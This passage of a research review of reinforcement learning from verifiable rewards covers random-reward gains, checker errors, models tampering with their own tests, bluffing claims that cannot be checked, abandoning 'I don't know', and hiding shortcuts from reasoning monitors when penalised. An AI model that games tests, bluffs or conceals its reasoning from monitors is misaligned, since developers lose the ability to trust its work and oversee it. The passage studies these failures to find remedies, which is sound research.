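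The first explanation is that the gain comes from GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can rise in one update. Likely tokens have more room to rise, so even random updates may strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well for it. If this explanation is right, the gain should disappear without the limit, and only models whose existing tendencies work well should benefit.

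A simpler possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Random rewards might just bring out memorised answers, and if so, they should not help on problems that weren't in the training data. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and on one uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable improvement.

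In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the strength of a model explains why it gains from random rewards. A model that is usually right has few wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce by accident, so strong models from any family should gain. They found gains in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen, and calculated that the bias from the probability limit is too small to act as a useful signal. The limit made the models more certain, but this alone did not make them more accurate.

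A newer experiment is hard to explain with any of the three. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain the results. They compared two checkpoints of one OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective data. Both trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so the same number of wrong answers were rewarded by chance. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average with one set of responses and 2.9 with another, while the later one gained 4.5 and 13.7. The gains therefore depended on the checkpoint as well as the responses it trained on.

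The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. They conclude that random updates can bring out abilities that a model has but does not yet use.

The most striking figures are for the best runs, though. One run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%, but the 16 runs in its group gained only 4.5 points on average. Finding the best run requires testing the runs against correct answers, so nobody could get that result from random rewards alone.

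The question remains open, and it also matters for studies of other rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. A method tested with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 can appear to work when almost any reward would have improved the score. A convincing test needs a random-reward run for comparison, a second model family, and problems newer than the model.

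### Models that alter their own tests

The files a coding agent works in often include the tests used to grade it. If nothing protects those tests, a model can pass by changing them and leaving the program broken, as in Countdown-Code. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that tried to tamper with the test, failed, went back to honest solutions, and later succeeded in tampering. By the end, it tampered with the test in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the problems. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

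*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compared ways to prevent reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one setting, the model could overwrite its tests, and in another, it gave medical advice and earned part of its reward for flattery. The researchers tried giving negative rewards to responses that a monitor had flagged. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the hack so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained where hacking was impossible, without a significant rise in hacking. But monitors missed some cases, and results varied between runs.

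Reward hacking can also be hard to produce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, hacking grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that weak tests had missed.

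The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS both found about 35%. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used them about 25% of the time and Qwen3 less than 5%.

In Countdown-Code, two Qwen models hacked heavily after seeing a few examples, while Llama did not, so Qwen models can't be assumed safe. One trick worked on every Countdown-Code puzzle, whereas EleutherAI's exploits differed from problem to problem, so a model had much less to gain from learning any one of them.

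### Which remedies work?

If the errors are random and their rates are known, algebra can remove them on average. Replace each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

and right responses average 1 again, while wrong ones average 0. The price is noise. With both error rates at 45%, $J$ is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 5.5 for an accepted response and −4.5 for a rejected one. The correction also has to come after GRPO has normalised the rewards, which would otherwise cancel it exactly.

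*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) includes a correction for checker errors that needs only the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. A small model can estimate this rate by rechecking about 10% of rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the researchers planted format errors, but corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points when the errors came from real checkers. The method failed when the answer key contained a model's own typical mistakes, and nobody has tested it against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

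Adding a second checker is a more practical way to reduce false negatives. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3% and took 25.7% more training time. *TinyV* reported a similar gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with about 6% more time per step.

Making the second checker more accurate can backfire. A language model that can accept answers the rules rejected may also accept wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues trained theirs to recognise more right answers, it did better on fixed examples, but the policy learned to fool it and peaked at only 55.6%.

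Zhang's results suggest repairing the test suites of a few tasks first. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions to each task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted well where training would reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80), and the worst 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of those programs. Better tests made the reward more accurate but hardly improved the model. They matter more where a model can exploit the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which securing the graders of tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks.

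Using a trusted checker now and then throughout training can keep training from stalling. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten, checker errors that had made accuracy level off too early mostly just slowed learning. The models usually still learned the trigger, but they also learned correct arithmetic. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty checker gives them all the same reward, so only the trusted steps change the model. One step in ten wasn't enough for "python", which needed a trusted check on every second step to prevent collapse.

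Moya and colleagues prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary. If a checker accepts two responses, the training record looks the same whether both are right or one is wrong, so analyzing the record can't distinguish the two cases. They therefore audit a sample of the accepted responses for correctness and use the results to adjust each update. In a language model whose reward had been rising while its accuracy fell, this reversed the trend. The adjustment has to be strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward, which fits the finding that "python" needed trusted checks far more often than the milder triggers did.

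## What does a reward teach besides the task?

Even an error-free checker can teach a model habits that nobody meant to reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever high-scoring responses have in common, including how they handle doubt and what they leave out of the written reasoning. Sycophancy learned from users' ratings is one such side effect, and others can appear while task scores keep rising.

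### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Most rewards for factual questions give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. They mainly criticize the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives only partial credit.

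Under GRPO, this incentive only ever discourages abstention. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. If the group also contains a right answer, training discourages the abstentions as strongly as the mistakes. In experiments described in *TruthRL* (2025) and *KARL* (2026), abstention fell to nearly zero early in training. In the *KARL* experiments, accuracy kept rising, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in abstention.

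The obvious remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns

$$p - (1-p)\lambda$$

on average, which is positive only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 sets the break-even chance at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The 10% guess now loses 0.8 points under the smallest of these penalties.

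Suppose a group of eight responses has two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions. With no penalty for wrong answers, GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1.73 and both the wrong answers and the abstentions −0.58. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the right answers get +1.44, the abstentions +0.16 and the wrong answers −1.12. In *TruthRL*, the reward with this penalty kept abstention at a meaningful level.

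Rewarding abstention works in much the same way. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer or an open statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA. A model could earn the maximum reward by stating uncertainty on every question, so the method relies on a KL penalty to preserve the answers the model already gets right.

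Without a suitable restraint, a model rewarded for saying "I don't know" may learn to decline every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the same reward of 0.3 points for "I don't know" had very different effects on two small models answering medical multiple-choice questions. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though it also declined to answer 41% of the questions. IBM's Granite declined all of them. On open-ended questions the reward did little, because the untrained models so rarely said "I don't know" that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

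Once a model always abstains, every response in a group earns the same reward and GRPO has no way to bring it back. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats such collapses as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Its preferred alternative resembles earlier work in which the model always answers but also states its confidence $q$. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reward of this kind is

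$$R = w\,c - (q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. With a weight $w$ on correctness, a model that is right with probability $p$ and states $p$ as its confidence earns $p(w-1+p)$ on average. If $w$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.3, it earns −0.06, so it would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong and state zero confidence, which earns 0. The paper therefore requires correctness to carry more weight than the confidence term.

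A fixed penalty also trains the model for only one level of caution, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. A wrong guess does more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that one model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. For example, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on a test of factual questions because GPT-5-mini often abstains, even though o4-mini gets over three-quarters of the questions wrong. When the questions state how errors count, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

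### When does training teach a model to bluff?

A reward can also favour an unsupported claim because nobody can check it. Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct. It can prove that the program has a bug by giving an input on which the program fails, but no set of tests can prove that a program is correct. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, it can bluff by calling a program correct and will always be rewarded when the tests miss a bug.

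Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a model will learn to bluff. Let the unchecked claim pay $b$, let a confirmed bug report pay $r$, and let $p$ be the share of the model's bug reports that the checker confirms before training. In a group that contains both, the average advantage favours honest attempts when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and both rewards are 1, the ratio is 0.7 and bluffing is the better strategy. Doubling the reward for a confirmed bug raises the ratio to 1.4.

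The experiment had seven conditions. Four used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language, where the model had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. In some of these, earlier training that rewarded only valid proofs had already improved the model. Two conditions used programs, and the last used school mathematics with a penalty for wrong answers. A run counted as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items, and as collapsed if it did so on at most 20%.

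| Condition | $p$ before training | Ratio at which every run collapsed | Ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after training on valid proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after training on valid proofs | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
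| Programs, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed. Some runs just below 1 survived because training made the model's honest attempts more successful before bluffs had replaced them. To check this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker survived and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

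In the mathematics condition, the safe claim is instead "I don't know", and collapse means that the model stops answering. By the same formula, the threshold is a penalty of $p/(1-p)$, or about 2.3 for a model that is right 70% of the time. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3. At about 9, where it should in principle answer when it is more than 90% sure, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. It could presumably have solved far more with near certainty, so a penalty that is right for an ideal test-taker can be much too harsh for training.

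Raising the reward for honest attempts also helps only up to a point. Models that learn to call bad programs "buggy" more often can start calling good ones buggy too. Before training, the two models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs. After training at a ratio of 2, they recognised 79% and 78%, but at a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%.

Bottman and Oblomkov's remedy is to start with a high reward and lower it once the model's attempts have improved. They tested this on the longer Datalog proofs, with the lower reward set so that the untrained model's ratio was 0.92. Three runs that began with the higher reward never fell below 67% honest. Three runs that used the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and recovered only to between 20% and 47%.

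The collapsed models still encoded the difference between the two kinds of puzzle. A simple classifier, fitted to the Datalog model's internal activations before reinforcement learning, could still distinguish them after the model had stopped reporting the difference. However, all of these models were small, and several conditions had only one run at each end. The experiments also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which shifts the threshold.

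### Less candid reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a task or took a shortcut, such as rigging a test. Penalising any response whose reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose passing the test earns 1 point, the penalty is 0.5, and an honest attempt passes 20% of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 points on average, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.5, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1.

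Because admitting the shortcut triggers the penalty, training suppresses the admission more reliably than the shortcut itself. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, but the admission appears only in responses that lose points, while the shortcut also appears in responses that don't.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which such a penalty accidentally reached a model's reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the last two measures can be combined, then for every 100 hacks at the start,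 about 11 of which went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of which went unmentioned.

Google tried computing the reward without the reasoning. In a comparable run with this change, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which can grow in any run with an exploitable checker.

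Google's general policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google considers reading a model's reasoning one of its most effective ways to catch misbehaviour, and that reading would become worthless if the model learned what the monitor looks for. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and hid the intent. For developers who don't want users to see raw reasoning, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it.

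Grading a model's reasoning only briefly may do less harm. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence mostly reassuring and said it reduced its author's concern by 80%.

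Another approach, which Siegel and Turpin describe in *Beyond the Black Box*, is to fine-tune a model to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, has influenced its answer. Models trained this way still learned to exploit such cues, but they almost always admitted it. The fine-tuning comes before the reward-based training and doesn't change the reward, so the incentive to exploit the cues remains.

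### A narrower range of answers

A reward for right answers gives a model no extra credit for finding more than one way to reach them. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, which gives it a 94% chance of solving each one within eight tries. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and drops it to zero on the other, its average single-try accuracy rises to 45%, but its average chance of success within eight tries falls to 50%.

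Ordinary policy gradients favour the methods a model already uses most, even when other methods are equally good. In the simplest case, where each method has its own logit, the average push on that logit is the method's probability times its advantage over the mean reward. If a model uses right method A 30% of the time and right method B 10%, and otherwise fails, then with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, both methods have an advantage of 0.6. But A's logit gets a push of 0.18 and B's only 0.06, so A becomes even more likely relative to B. (Distillation with reverse KL has a similar bias.) A KL penalty counteracts the policy-gradient bias, because at the optimum of the penalised objective two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they started with, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

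The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning did better on single tries than one trained on a teacher's text, but solved slightly fewer problems when given eight tries. This compares two training methods, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning took away anything the model could do before.

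The Qwen team's experiment did compare the model before and after training, and found no loss. Single-try accuracy rose, while success within 64 tries stayed the same. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but didn't solve new ones. Only three AIME 2024 problems were still unsolved, so the test could barely have shown a gain, but it would have shown a loss of even one problem.

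In the entropy-aware distillation study, an entropy bonus kept predictions varied but led to lower accuracy than forward KL. *DAPO*'s higher limit for rare tokens preserved variety in reinforcement learning and came with a small gain in accuracy.

A more direct change would be to reward the model for at least one success in $k$ tries. This multiplies the usual gradient for a problem by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it in one try. With eight tries, a problem the model solves 5% of the time counts 5.6 times as much, and one it solves half the time counts 0.06 times as much. This reward suits a system that can check many attempts and keep the best, but it removes most of the pressure to be right the first time.

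### Spread to other conduct

A model that learns to exploit a grader can also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the training task. Anthropic reported this in 2025 for models trained on its own coding tasks. It is less clear how reliably this happens elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They got reward hacking consistently, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently across models, tests and runs.

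In their comparison runs, which used the same training with the exploits disabled, most models showed less misalignment on some of the tests. They also varied the KL penalty. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, a stronger penalty came with less misalignment, but the model's reasoning omitted the hack more often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain why the results differ so much.
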